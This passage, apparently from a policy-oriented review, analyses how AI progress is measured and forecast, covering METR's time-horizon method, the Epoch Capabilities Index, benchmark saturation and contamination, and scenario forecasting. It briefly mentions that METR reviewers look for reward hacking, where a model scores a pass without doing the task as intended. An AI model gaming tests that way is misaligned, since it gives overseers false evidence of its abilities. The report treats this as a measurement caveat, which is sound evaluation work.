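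On either assumption, AI systems became able to do tasks of several hours somewhat ahead of schedule, but they cannot yet do tasks of several days. At the current pace, the length of the tasks they can do would grow from eight hours to 64 in three doublings, which would take 11 months. Starting from four hours, it would take a little over 14 months. The outlook for 2030 would then come true in late 2027 or early 2028.

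The types of task match better. METR's software tasks are mostly self-contained, with clear criteria for success, which is what the 2026 edition means by "well-scoped". Models do worse when the work calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. That doesn't count against the outlook, which already included a warning that the tasks behind its trend leave out the messiness of real work.

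The outlook was too slow mainly because it extrapolated from a six-year average. The LessWrong post estimated that task lengths were growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Tenfold annual growth means doubling every 3.6 months, the same rate that Faisal reports for November. A long average is reasonable when recent data are noisy, but the 2026 edition could have shown both rates.

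The OECD's estimates are for 50 percent success, so a working week is easier to compare with them at the same success rate. Forty hours is ten times the mid-2030 estimate of four hours if progress "stalls", close to the 48 hours if it "slows", and far below the 576 hours if it "continues", though 3.6-month doublings would reach 576 hours by early 2028. The "stalls" figure was out of date before the paper appeared in February. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writes that by January the best measured model succeeded about half the time at tasks of around five hours.

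### Scenarios without probabilities

Hobbs and colleagues do not assign probabilities to their scenarios because they consider the future too uncertain. Their experts held very different views and had little confidence in their own predictions, so an average of their nine guesses would have looked more precise than the experts' actual views.

Scenarios without probabilities also have a diplomatic advantage. Governments that disagree about AI can all accept that four futures are possible, but would find it harder to accept one official probability that machines will match human workers by 2030. Such scenarios can still be useful. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes its scenarios as tools for "stress-testing and developing policy" and says that they are not predictions. This use fits Bengio's advice to choose policies that work however fast AI improves.

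The drawback is that almost nothing could prove the scenarios wrong. They range from a plateau at 2025 levels to machines that match or surpass people at most cognitive work, and nearly any outcome in 2030 will fall within that range. METR's results have exceeded the four-hour figure, but the "progress stalls" scenario remains possible because Hobbs and colleagues allow for rapid progress until 2027 followed by a plateau.

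As with the UN report, governments can't judge how much to spend on expensive precautions without probabilities for the scenarios. The OECD's experts expected performance in 2030 to match the "slows" and "continues" scenarios, and considered the other two possible. The 2026 edition's chapter leaves this out and reports little consensus about which path is most likely. It advises policymakers to watch indicators such as tests on real-world tasks and the rate of algorithmic innovation, but it doesn't specify what results would favor one scenario over another.

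Cotra, who now works at METR, took the opposite approach in January 2026, forecasting that the best model would reach 24 hours at 50 percent success by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. By March she thought this much too conservative, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error of 5 to 66 hours. If November's result of a working week is a 50 percent figure, it falls at the upper end of her range, though it was measured on a revised set of tasks. One result there doesn't make the forecast bad, but anyone can see which way it missed and by roughly how much.

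The 2026 edition also includes a forecast by experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, who gave even odds that AI would score 55 percent on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027 and 75 percent by 2030. The UN panel's chart shows a best FrontierMath score of 88 percent in 2026. The forecast and the chart may not cover exactly the same problems, but the forecast was almost certainly too low.

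Defenders of scenarios can reasonably say that misses like this are why the OECD declined to give odds. But a government that had planned around the experts' numbers would have known by mid-2026 to revise its plans. It would have had no such warning from the four scenarios, because all of them were still possible.

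## METR's time horizon: measuring progress by task length

The UN panel's sentence about days and weeks and the International AI Safety Report's outlook for 2030 both extend the trend in time horizons that METR first published in March 2025. METR usually reports the horizon as the length of task that an AI can complete with 50 percent success, and it measures length by the time a skilled person needs. METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

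Hours are a convenient unit because they have no maximum. They also allow comparison between models whose abilities are too far apart for an ordinary benchmark. A test easy enough for GPT-2, from 2019, would be far too easy for any model released in 2025.

### How METR gets from tasks to hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six tasks, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a person at most 30 seconds. Most of the others take between a minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. A computer scores every attempt.

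METR then paid people with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks as quickly as they could. They generally got the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. For 21 of the tasks, the researchers had no human times, so they used their own estimates.

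The people who set these times were new to each task. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few real jobs from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintain it. A two-hour task in METR's sense takes a new freelancer two hours, but at the same ratios, someone who knew the project would need 7 to 24 minutes.

The models work inside a scaffold, a program that gives them tools and returns the results of their actions. METR adjusts the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, then runs each model on every test task. The 2025 paper used about eight runs per task, and METR now uses six. Reviewers check whether the model had enough tokens and look for reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing score without doing the task as intended. They correct the results accordingly.

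For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success to the logarithm of human time:

logit *p* = *α* − *β* · log2(*t*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model completes a task, and *t* is the task's length in minutes. The logit of *p* is the natural logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). *α* is the logit for a one-minute task, and *β* is how much the logit falls each time the task length doubles. At 50 percent the odds are even and the logit is zero, so the 50 percent horizon is *t* = 2^(*α*/*β*).

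Suppose a model has a 50 percent horizon of 240 minutes and *β* is 0.6. Its chance of success is 35 percent on an eight-hour task and 65 percent on a two-hour one. For an 80 percent chance, the odds have to rise from 1 to 4, which adds 1.39 to their natural logarithm. Each halving of the task's length adds 0.6, so this takes about 2.3 halvings, which gives an 80 percent horizon of about 48 minutes. If the curve were flatter, with a *β* of 0.4, the 80 percent horizon would be about 22 minutes.

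The formula assumes that each doubling of length makes a task harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that this is roughly right except for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI.

The 50 percent is also an average, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50 percent chance on every task, a user who tried each one four times would have succeeded at least once on 94 percent of them. In practice, extra attempts probably wouldn't have helped on the third that it always failed.

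### The seven-month doubling of 2025

Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's horizon against its release date. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds, and that of OpenAI's o3, from 2025, was 110 minutes. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons and found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240 days. They calculated the interval by bootstrapping, which here meant redrawing the data at random 10,000 times and fitting the line again each time.

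They trusted this rate more than the horizon of any single model. If the two-hour tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon is too long, but the slope of the line hardly changes. Even if all the horizons were ten times too long, models would reach any given length only 3.3 doublings later than the chart suggests, which is just under two years at the 2025 rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) also found that uncertainty in the human times affected the doubling time much less than the horizons.

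But this defense holds only if the error is about the same for short and long tasks. If METR overestimates how long people take on the longest tasks but not on shorter ones, it will overstate the newest models' time horizons the most, and the trend will look too steep.

One of the paper's checks suggests that the measured growth rate can depend heavily on how researchers determine how long tasks take humans. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from public software projects, using annotators' estimates of how long each problem takes. Horizons also grew exponentially on these problems, but they doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from 2024 on METR's own tasks. The annotators may have underestimated how long an outsider needs for the easier problems, which would understate older models' horizons and make growth look faster.

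Real work is often messier than a test, so Kwa and colleagues also rated their longer tasks on 16 factors, such as whether the environment changes while the model works. Models did worse on the messier tasks of a given length, but their performance improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. Samples of failed runs suggest models had become better at learning from mistakes. In 12 of 31 failed runs, GPT-4 kept repeating actions that had already failed, while the newer o1 did so in 2 of 32. Half of o1's sampled failures came from giving up too early, though the tasks it failed were harder than those GPT-4 failed.

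In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs, often with weaker data. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a government cannot judge the prospects of its bookkeepers or nurses from results on software tasks.

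In the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues also forecast that the horizon will pass one month (counted as 167 working hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031 if the trend continues. They call this a naive extrapolation, but it is easy to check as long as someone can measure a horizon that long.

### New tasks and a faster rate

By late 2025, METR had few tasks left that the best models could not do. *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR also removed 15 tasks and revised 53, because some had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that models could exploit.

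The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days. It had little room to change, because METR kept its old estimates for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them. For the period since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days on the old suite to 131 on the new one, with a 95 percent interval of 107 to 161. For the period since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89.

Both measurements cover the same period, so AI progress cannot explain the difference. The new suite gave older models shorter horizons and newer models longer ones. For example, the estimate fell by 57 percent for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55 percent for GPT-5. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It considers the new suite better overall, but a forecaster who used the old suite in December and the new one in February would have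 had to shorten their estimate of the doubling time by a fifth, even with no new models.

METR changed its testing software at the same time. This had less effect, although GPT-4o's horizon on the original tasks fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, apparently because the model performed slightly better with the old scaffold.

### The measurement ceiling

The new tasks lasted only a few months before the best models outgrew them as well. METR's estimates for some leading models show how quickly the uncertainty grew:

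| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

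The first five rows are from January 2026. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, so later figures for those models may differ a little.

To find the point where a curve crosses 50 percent, METR needs tasks on both sides of it. Cotra counted 19 software tasks of more than eight hours in the suite, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, leaving only five that it never solved. When a bootstrap sample leaves out most of those five, the fitted curve crosses 50 percent at a much longer task length, which is why the upper limit is 66 hours.

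METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, when only five of the 228 tasks in its suite took 16 hours or more. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* quotes METR's description of the result as "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks". METR said the suite could still show that a much more capable model was better, but not reliably by how much. METR stopped giving precise estimates above 16 hours.

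METR also had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the others. The top of the scale therefore depended on a few tasks and, for most of them, on someone's judgment of how long a person would take.

This kind of saturation makes forecasts as hard to check as MMLU's did, even though it does not produce a flat line. Cotra's January forecast was for a time horizon of 24 hours, so nobody could have settled it with the task suite that existed when she made it.

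### The update of November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues used a revised task suite for the November update and noted in its title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". They tested public models to help judge how much AI is speeding up its own development. Two weeks earlier, METR had studied the same question with inside access in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

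The revised suite has more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. According to Faisal, most of its human times are estimates, understandably, since timing several experts on a task that takes weeks would be slow and expensive. But the SWE-bench Verified result is a reason for caution, because that benchmark also used estimated times and its doubling time was half as long.

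The resulting doubling time is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This is much shorter than the seven months in the original paper, but it falls between METR's January estimates of 89 days for the period since 2024 and 131 days for the period since 2023. The new figure is better evidence that the fast growth of recent years has continued than that it has sped up again.

The two best-known results of 2026 fit a range of rates, so they do little to confirm the new doubling time of 3.6 months, which depends on the whole series of models. Mythos Preview had a horizon of 16 hours in the March test. By the November report, about eight months later, recent models could reportedly manage a working week of 40 hours. That is 2.5 times as long, or 1.3 doublings, while the new rate would give 2.2. The difference does not refute the new rate, because Mythos Preview's horizon could have been anywhere from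 8.5 to 55 hours, the tasks have changed, and the latest models came out some time before the report.

### Tasks that need judgment

METR added the open-ended tasks because much of AI research consists of decisions that no program can grade, such as which idea to pursue. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

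METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year ago. This means the newest models are just about acceptable at this work by METR's own standard, though still much weaker at it than at coding. Some news reports, such as the one by Newsroom America, said that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. That differs from METR's ratings, makes the result sound worse than it was and hides the improvement.

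It is less clear how fast models are improving at judgment-laden tasks. METR has only a few such tasks, and a rating relative to a bar cannot be converted into hours or extrapolated as a trend line. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the post, told MIT Technology Review that these tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

Progress on the two kinds of task will probably differ because of how developers train models. They use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best in fields such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. METR's original tasks also have answers a computer can check, because that makes hundreds of runs practical. The time horizon therefore mostly measures performance on the kind of work that is easiest to train a model to do.

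Similarly, OpenAI reported in the week of the update that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the tasks in METR's original suite. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when someone judges their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

### Whether 50 percent is too low

A critic can fairly ask why METR's main figure is for 50 percent success and not 95 or 99. A tool that fails half the time is of little use for work that nobody checks.

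METR answers that it can't measure such high levels well. In the worked example above, the model with a four-hour horizon would have a 99 percent horizon of just over a minute. To measure that, METR would need many more very short tasks, which are hard to design and to time people on. A few faulty tasks could also ruin the result. If 2 percent of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect model would score only 98 percent.

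METR also argues that the choice of success level makes little difference to the trend. In the 2025 paper, 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons, but they doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. METR expects horizons at higher levels to follow a similar path.

This answer is reasonable for someone who wants to know how fast AI is improving, but it is less useful to a manager deciding which tasks to give AI, who needs the 80 percent horizon itself. The 50 and 80 percent horizons also have not always moved together. In late 2025, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, two-thirds longer than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 2 hours and 53 minutes. At 80 percent success, Opus 4.5's horizon was 27 minutes, compared with 32 for the OpenAI model. The intervals are wide, but anyone who tracked only the 50 percent horizon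 would have seen a large advance, while the 80 percent horizon showed none.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is the bigger problem. Naam compared the 80 percent horizons that OpenAI and Google reported for tasks inside their companies with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. The extrapolated figures were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

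The success rate is the same on both sides, so it cannot explain the gap. The messiness of real work probably explains some of it, and so may Naam's extrapolation of the METR horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Critics have also pointed out that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. For these reasons, the exact multiples deserve little weight. But the direction of the gap matches what OpenAI reported about its own models, and even a fivefold gap would matter a great deal to anyone planning to replace staff.

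### How much a forecast depends on the rate

If the horizon is now *H* and doubles every *d* months, it will be *H* × 2^(*m*/*d*) after *m* months. The table starts from 16 hours and uses the two doubling times in the UN panel's chart, 6.6 and 4.6 months, and the 3.6 months from November:

| Doubling time | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6 months | 56 hours | About 700 hours |
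| 4.6 months | 98 hours | About 3,600 hours |
| 3.6 months | 161 hours | About 16,400 hours |

After a year, the slowest rate gives a time horizon of about a week and a half of work, and the fastest gives almost a month. After three years, the slowest gives about four months and the fastest gives more than eight years.

The forecast also depends on the starting value. Mythos Preview's interval was 8.5 to 55 hours, and with a doubling time of 4.6 months, those limits grow to 52 and 335 hours in a year. That range is wider than the whole first column of the table. A panel forecasting one year ahead would therefore gain more from a better measurement of today's models than from settling the argument about doubling times, though the doubling time matters more for a forecast three years ahead.

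Growth may also not stay exponential. For models released up to March 2025, an exponential curve fits much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a particular date. METR rejects a logistic curve over time, which starts out exponential and then levels off, because it sees no sign of slowing. But it notes that the early part of such a curve looks just like exponential growth, and that tiny changes in the data would lead to very different estimates of the final level. Readers of the chart would therefore get little warning of a plateau before growth starts to slow.

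So far, forecasts based on the trend have been too low. If today's best models have a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours and it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will pass 167 hours in the summer of 2027, a year before the earliest date in the 2025 paper's range. Forecasters who correct for past caution can also predict too much progress. In March 2026, after her January forecast had begun to look too low, Cotra guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. The horizon reported in November, a working week, is well short of that.

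The larger numbers in the table may not mean much. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them separately at the same time. Cotra suspects that most very long projects can be partly split up in this way. Debugging one failing test is almost impossible to divide among several people, but a team can easily divide a month of work on a website.

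If long projects were just collections of shorter tasks, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some acting as managers. The horizon would then jump from weeks to years without a comparable jump in ability. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because splitting a six-month project so neatly that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. One of her colleagues at METR has proposed measuring such projects by the calendar time a large team of people would need, which would count only the work that a team cannot do in parallel.

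## The Epoch Capabilities Index: one scale from many benchmarks

METR extends its scale by writing longer tasks, which is slow and expensive. Epoch AI, the research group behind the UN panel's charts, has a cheaper method. It combines existing results from dozens of benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The index addresses saturation, which usually happens to a benchmark within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. Of the tests in the UN panel's first chart, GPQA Diamond is almost saturated, while the best score on Humanity's Last Exam would need another 20 months to rise from 45 to 90 percent at its pace up to early 2026.

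Faulty questions can lower the ceiling further. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives an error rate of 43 percent for the main part of FrontierMath's first edition, so a perfect model would have scored about 57 percent on that part. The 88 percent that the UN panel's chart shows for FrontierMath is therefore probably not an ordinary score on that edition.

### How benchmarks wear out

A benchmark can still be useful when models score high on it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the best score anyone has seen. If the top models are indistinguishable but far from the ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation, because a new kind of model may still pull ahead.

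They studied 60 text benchmarks and compared the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the gap that chance could produce:

*S* = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

Here *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the two scores and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. *S* is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with chance error. It was at least 0.7, the paper's threshold for "high", on 29 of the 60 benchmarks. Scores on some of those may have stagnated below the ceiling, since the formula doesn't account for how close they are to it.

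The count also depends on how a test's questions are counted. To stop huge tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of *n* questions as if it had only √*n*. Suppose the best model scores 95 percent on 400 questions and the fifth-best scores 91. The test gets a high *S* of 0.78 when treated as 20 questions, but only 0.007 when treated as 400, which puts it in the lowest of their five categories. When they used the full number of questions for all 60 benchmarks, only 18 percent stayed in the same category but the ranking changed little, so the finding that nearly half are saturated is much less robust than the ranking.

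A benchmark's age and size predicted saturation best. Of benchmarks less than two years old, 43 percent were saturated, compared with 55 percent of those over five years old. The result for size is partly due to how *S* is calculated, because a smaller test has a larger chance error, which raises *S*.

One suspected cause is contamination, meaning that a model's training data include the test questions or close copies of them. Public benchmarks are on the internet, where developers get much of their training data. Contamination inflates scores, and if it gets worse from year to year, scores will rise faster than ability.

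The four private benchmarks in the study were about as saturated as the public ones, although keeping questions secret should help prevent saturation. Four is a small sample, so this is weak evidence. But a secret test can still become less useful, because developers learn what kind of problem it contains and train on similar ones.

### Placing models and tests on one scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out the method behind the index. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind adapted item response theory, a family of statistical methods that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. They treat a whole benchmark as a single item, because results for individual questions are often unavailable. Their equation is:

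score(*m*, *b*) = *σ*(*α*_b · (*C*_m − *D*_b))

*C*_m is the capability of model *m* and *D*_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b*. The function *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50 percent. The slope *α*_b measures how sharply scores rise around that point, and it depends on how much the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty.

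An example shows how the method places a model on the scale when it has not been run on every benchmark. The example uses two benchmarks, Easy and Hard, both with a slope of 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. Easy's difficulty is 0 by definition.

- Model A scores 88 percent on Easy. The curve reaches 88 percent at 2, so A's capability is 2.
- A scores 27 percent on Hard. The curve reaches 27 percent at −1, so Hard is one unit above A, at 3.
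- Model B takes only Hard and scores 62 percent. The curve reaches 62 percent at 0.5, so B's capability is 3.5.

The equation now predicts that B would score 97 percent on Easy. The gap between A and B is 35 percentage points on Hard but only 9 on Easy, which shows why a saturated test is a poor measure of progress.

The estimates in the example all depend on model A, because it is the only link between the tests. Suppose some of Easy's questions were in A's training data, and A would have scored 73 percent without them. Then A's true capability would be 1, Hard's difficulty would be 2, and B's capability would be 2.5. The contamination in A's score would have raised the estimate of B's capability by one unit.

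Real data link models and benchmarks through many scores, so a single bad score matters less. The researchers used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They dropped models with three or fewer scores, then found the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best matched the remaining scores.

The index has since grown to 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards, and relies on developers' own reports for the other 14, which are mostly older tests. Google DeepMind, whose models are on the scale, paid for the paper, but Epoch AI's *Overview* says that Epoch has full rights over the index.

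### What a point means

The equation uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding five to every capability and difficulty score would not change its result. The researchers therefore had to choose a zero point, and they used the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the public index rescales these numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 index points. Because the zero is arbitrary, a score of 150 does not mean 15 percent more ability than 130.

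A difference in points predicts a difference in benchmark scores. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, one extra unit multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7. Nobody has shown that equal steps bring equal gains in usefulness, or even that they feel equal. In the paper, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 1 unit, though many people found the earlier step more impressive.

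### The forecast for October 2028

The best models gained 0.55 units a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Three more years at that rate gives the 4.4 units that the paper projects for October 2028. To give the number some meaning, the researchers compared their capability scores with METR's time horizons and found a close fit:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 · *C* − 4.58)

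They translate the projection into a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95 percent interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These appear to be calendar weeks of 168 hours, since the formula gives 17 only with weeks of that length. In 40-hour working weeks, the forecast is about 71 weeks, well over a year of one person's work.

The formula is exponential, so the result is very sensitive to the projected score. The paper gives that score as 4.4 in one place and 4.5 in another, which the formula converts to 11 and 17 weeks. When the researchers added their sparse data from before 2023, the trend fell to 0.42 units a year and the projected score to 3.8. The formula converts that to about 210 hours, or slightly more than one calendar week, which is below the published interval. The interval evidently leaves out the uncertainty about which years to use.

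The recent data are probably the better choice. In a backtest, the researchers extended the trend from September 2024, just before the first reasoning models. This extrapolation slightly underestimated the following year's progress, and the longer series would have missed by more. This was only one test, though a deliberately difficult one. The forecast has also remained accurate since. The same line gives a time horizon of roughly 40 to 57 hours for November 2026, when METR's latest figure was reportedly a working week.

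The paper estimates that if training compute stopped growing, better algorithms alone would still add about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. Across that range, the halt in compute growth would reduce annual progress by anywhere from a tenth to four-fifths.

### Did progress speed up in April 2024?

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, but bases the trend only on the 17 that set a new record. Epoch fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend, tried 5,000 dates for the bend and kept the one with the smallest error, 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 index points per year before that date and 15.5 per year after it. The UN panel's figures of 8.1 and 15.3 apparently come from an earlier version of the analysis.

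A line with a bend always fits at least as well as one without, so Epoch compared the two using two criteria that penalize the extra complexity. The bent line scored better on both. When Epoch resampled the 17 points 2,000 times, the bent line scored better in 80 to 90 percent of the samples, depending on the criterion. Some speed-up is therefore likely, but its size and date are much less certain. The 90 percent interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

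Part of the problem is that the early scores are imprecise. GPT-4's interval in this analysis is 18 points wide, which is more than two years of progress at the old rate. A panel should also be wary of treating any such bend as a warning. The Rosetta Stone paper tested a similar detector on simulated histories. The detector usually detected a doubling of the rate within two or three months, but it also reported a speed-up in 38 percent of the histories that had none.

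Epoch AI returned to the question in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which compares eight curve shapes on four measures. For each measure, Epoch fitted the curves to the earlier data, checked how well they predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test. On three of the four measures (the index, METR's horizons and a combined mathematics score), separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

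This may explain why the bend falls in April, although the first reasoning models came out in September. Epoch's two lines have to meet, so if progress jumped, the closest fit would bend before the jump. But the two lines were fitted with hindsight, since nobody in mid-2024 could have drawn a trend for models that did not yet exist. Several curves that keep getting steeper also predicted well, and Epoch concludes that it cannot determine a precise growth rate.

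The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no speed-up. Models get five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not trained for these conditions. The data from before reasoning models cover only about a year, so a real change could have gone unnoticed. Still, the three measures that did show a speed-up mostly cover coding and mathematics, the fields that developers can most easily train for, and AI progress may have sped up much less in other areas.

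The way Epoch collects scores could add to the effect. Epoch takes each model's best result across settings, including how long the model can reason. Reasoning models have more of these settings than older models did, and they can use far more computing power on an answer. Some of the speed-up would then come from larger computing budgets. This is real progress for users who can pay for it, but budgets may not keep growing at the same rate.

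METR's time horizons also started growing faster in 2024, but this is only modest support for the acceleration in the index. Both measures rely on software tasks, and Epoch now includes METR's time horizons among the index's 59 benchmarks.

### The index in late 2026

Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimated a trend of 14 points a year for reasoning models, compared with 6 for earlier models. Claude Fable 5 then held the record, having scored 162.5 on its release in June. No model released in July or the first half of August beat it, and by mid-August the trend line was at 164.5, two points above its score.

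Epoch also published the line's projected value for each week, which makes this one of the few dated forecasts of general AI capability. The projection is 168.8 for 3 December (90 percent interval 165.2 to 175.0) and 170.0 for 1 January 2027 (166.2 to 176.4). But the intervals are for the next model that sets a record. If progress stalled and no model set one, no score would fall outside the intervals, and the forecast could not be shown wrong. A forecast of the best score on a given date could be checked even then.

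Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, led the index by mid-November. On 4 November, Epoch switched the index to a new statistical method, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates, but a fair check of the September forecast against these models needs scores from the old method. Epoch has published its code and the September data, so outsiders could calculate those scores.

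People who bet on the index face the same difficulty. In early 2026, traders on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* gave a 62 percent chance that the year's best score would be 170 or higher, almost exactly the value Epoch's line reaches at the end of the year. If the meaning of the scores changes, the market's rules allow whoever settles the bets to adjust the numbers or declare the result ambiguous.

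### Which tests, and how many abilities?

Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. The Rosetta Stone paper tested how much the selection matters by dropping benchmarks at random 100 times, and the yearly gain stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95 percent of the trials. This suggests that the result does not depend heavily on any single benchmark, but the test would not reveal a bias in the whole collection. The paper says the collection probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning, and a random selection from it will lean the same way.

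The index also needs a steady supply of hard tests. Claude Fable 5's 90 percent interval is 6.4 points wide, equivalent to more than five months of progress at the current rate, while the interval for o3, from April 2025, is 3.2 points wide. Uncertainty grows with distance from GPT-5's score, which is 150 by definition, but a shortage of tests that are hard for the newest models probably also widens the interval.

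A more basic objection is that ability is not one thing. The paper acknowledges this but reports that one number predicts most scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it accounts for 81 percent of the variation on average. The exceptions follow a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, where models work out where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI also acknowledges that specialized models can score low on the index even if they are very capable in their own field.

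The danger for a panel is inferring how well a model can do a particular job from its general score on the index. In November, Epoch gave real tasks from its own work to six models, including the two at the top of the index, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Developers may also train their models to do well on specific benchmarks. The Rosetta Stone paper looked for this by comparing benchmarks on which a leading developer had published a score with benchmarks on which none had. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to between two and three months of progress. This gap could easily be due to chance, since random splits of the benchmarks often produced one as large.

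This is some evidence against crude cheating on famous tests. But the comparison would not show whether a developer had trained a model on problems like those in a benchmark without publishing a score, or the effect of general training on coding and mathematics, which would raise results in both groups.

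## Two re-analyses of the evidence behind the trend lines

The UN panel, the International AI Safety Report and the OECD all use METR's time horizons, so a flaw in those figures affects all three. Two detailed re-analyses appeared in the second half of 2026. Drew Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve. Costa, working alone, tried to forecast AI milestones from public records, but found the records inadequate for this and published an audit of them instead.

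### Where longer tasks are hardly any harder

METR assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian assume only that longer tasks are never easier on average, and let the data decide how much harder they are:

logit *p* = *α* − *β* · *f*(log2(*t*))

This re-analysis replaces the straight line *f* in METR's formula with a spline, a smooth curve that can bend but never turns downward. All 26 AI systems share the same *f* and *β*, but each has its own *α*, which represents its ability. METR had also tried splines, but it fitted a separate one to each system, and they predicted no better than straight lines.

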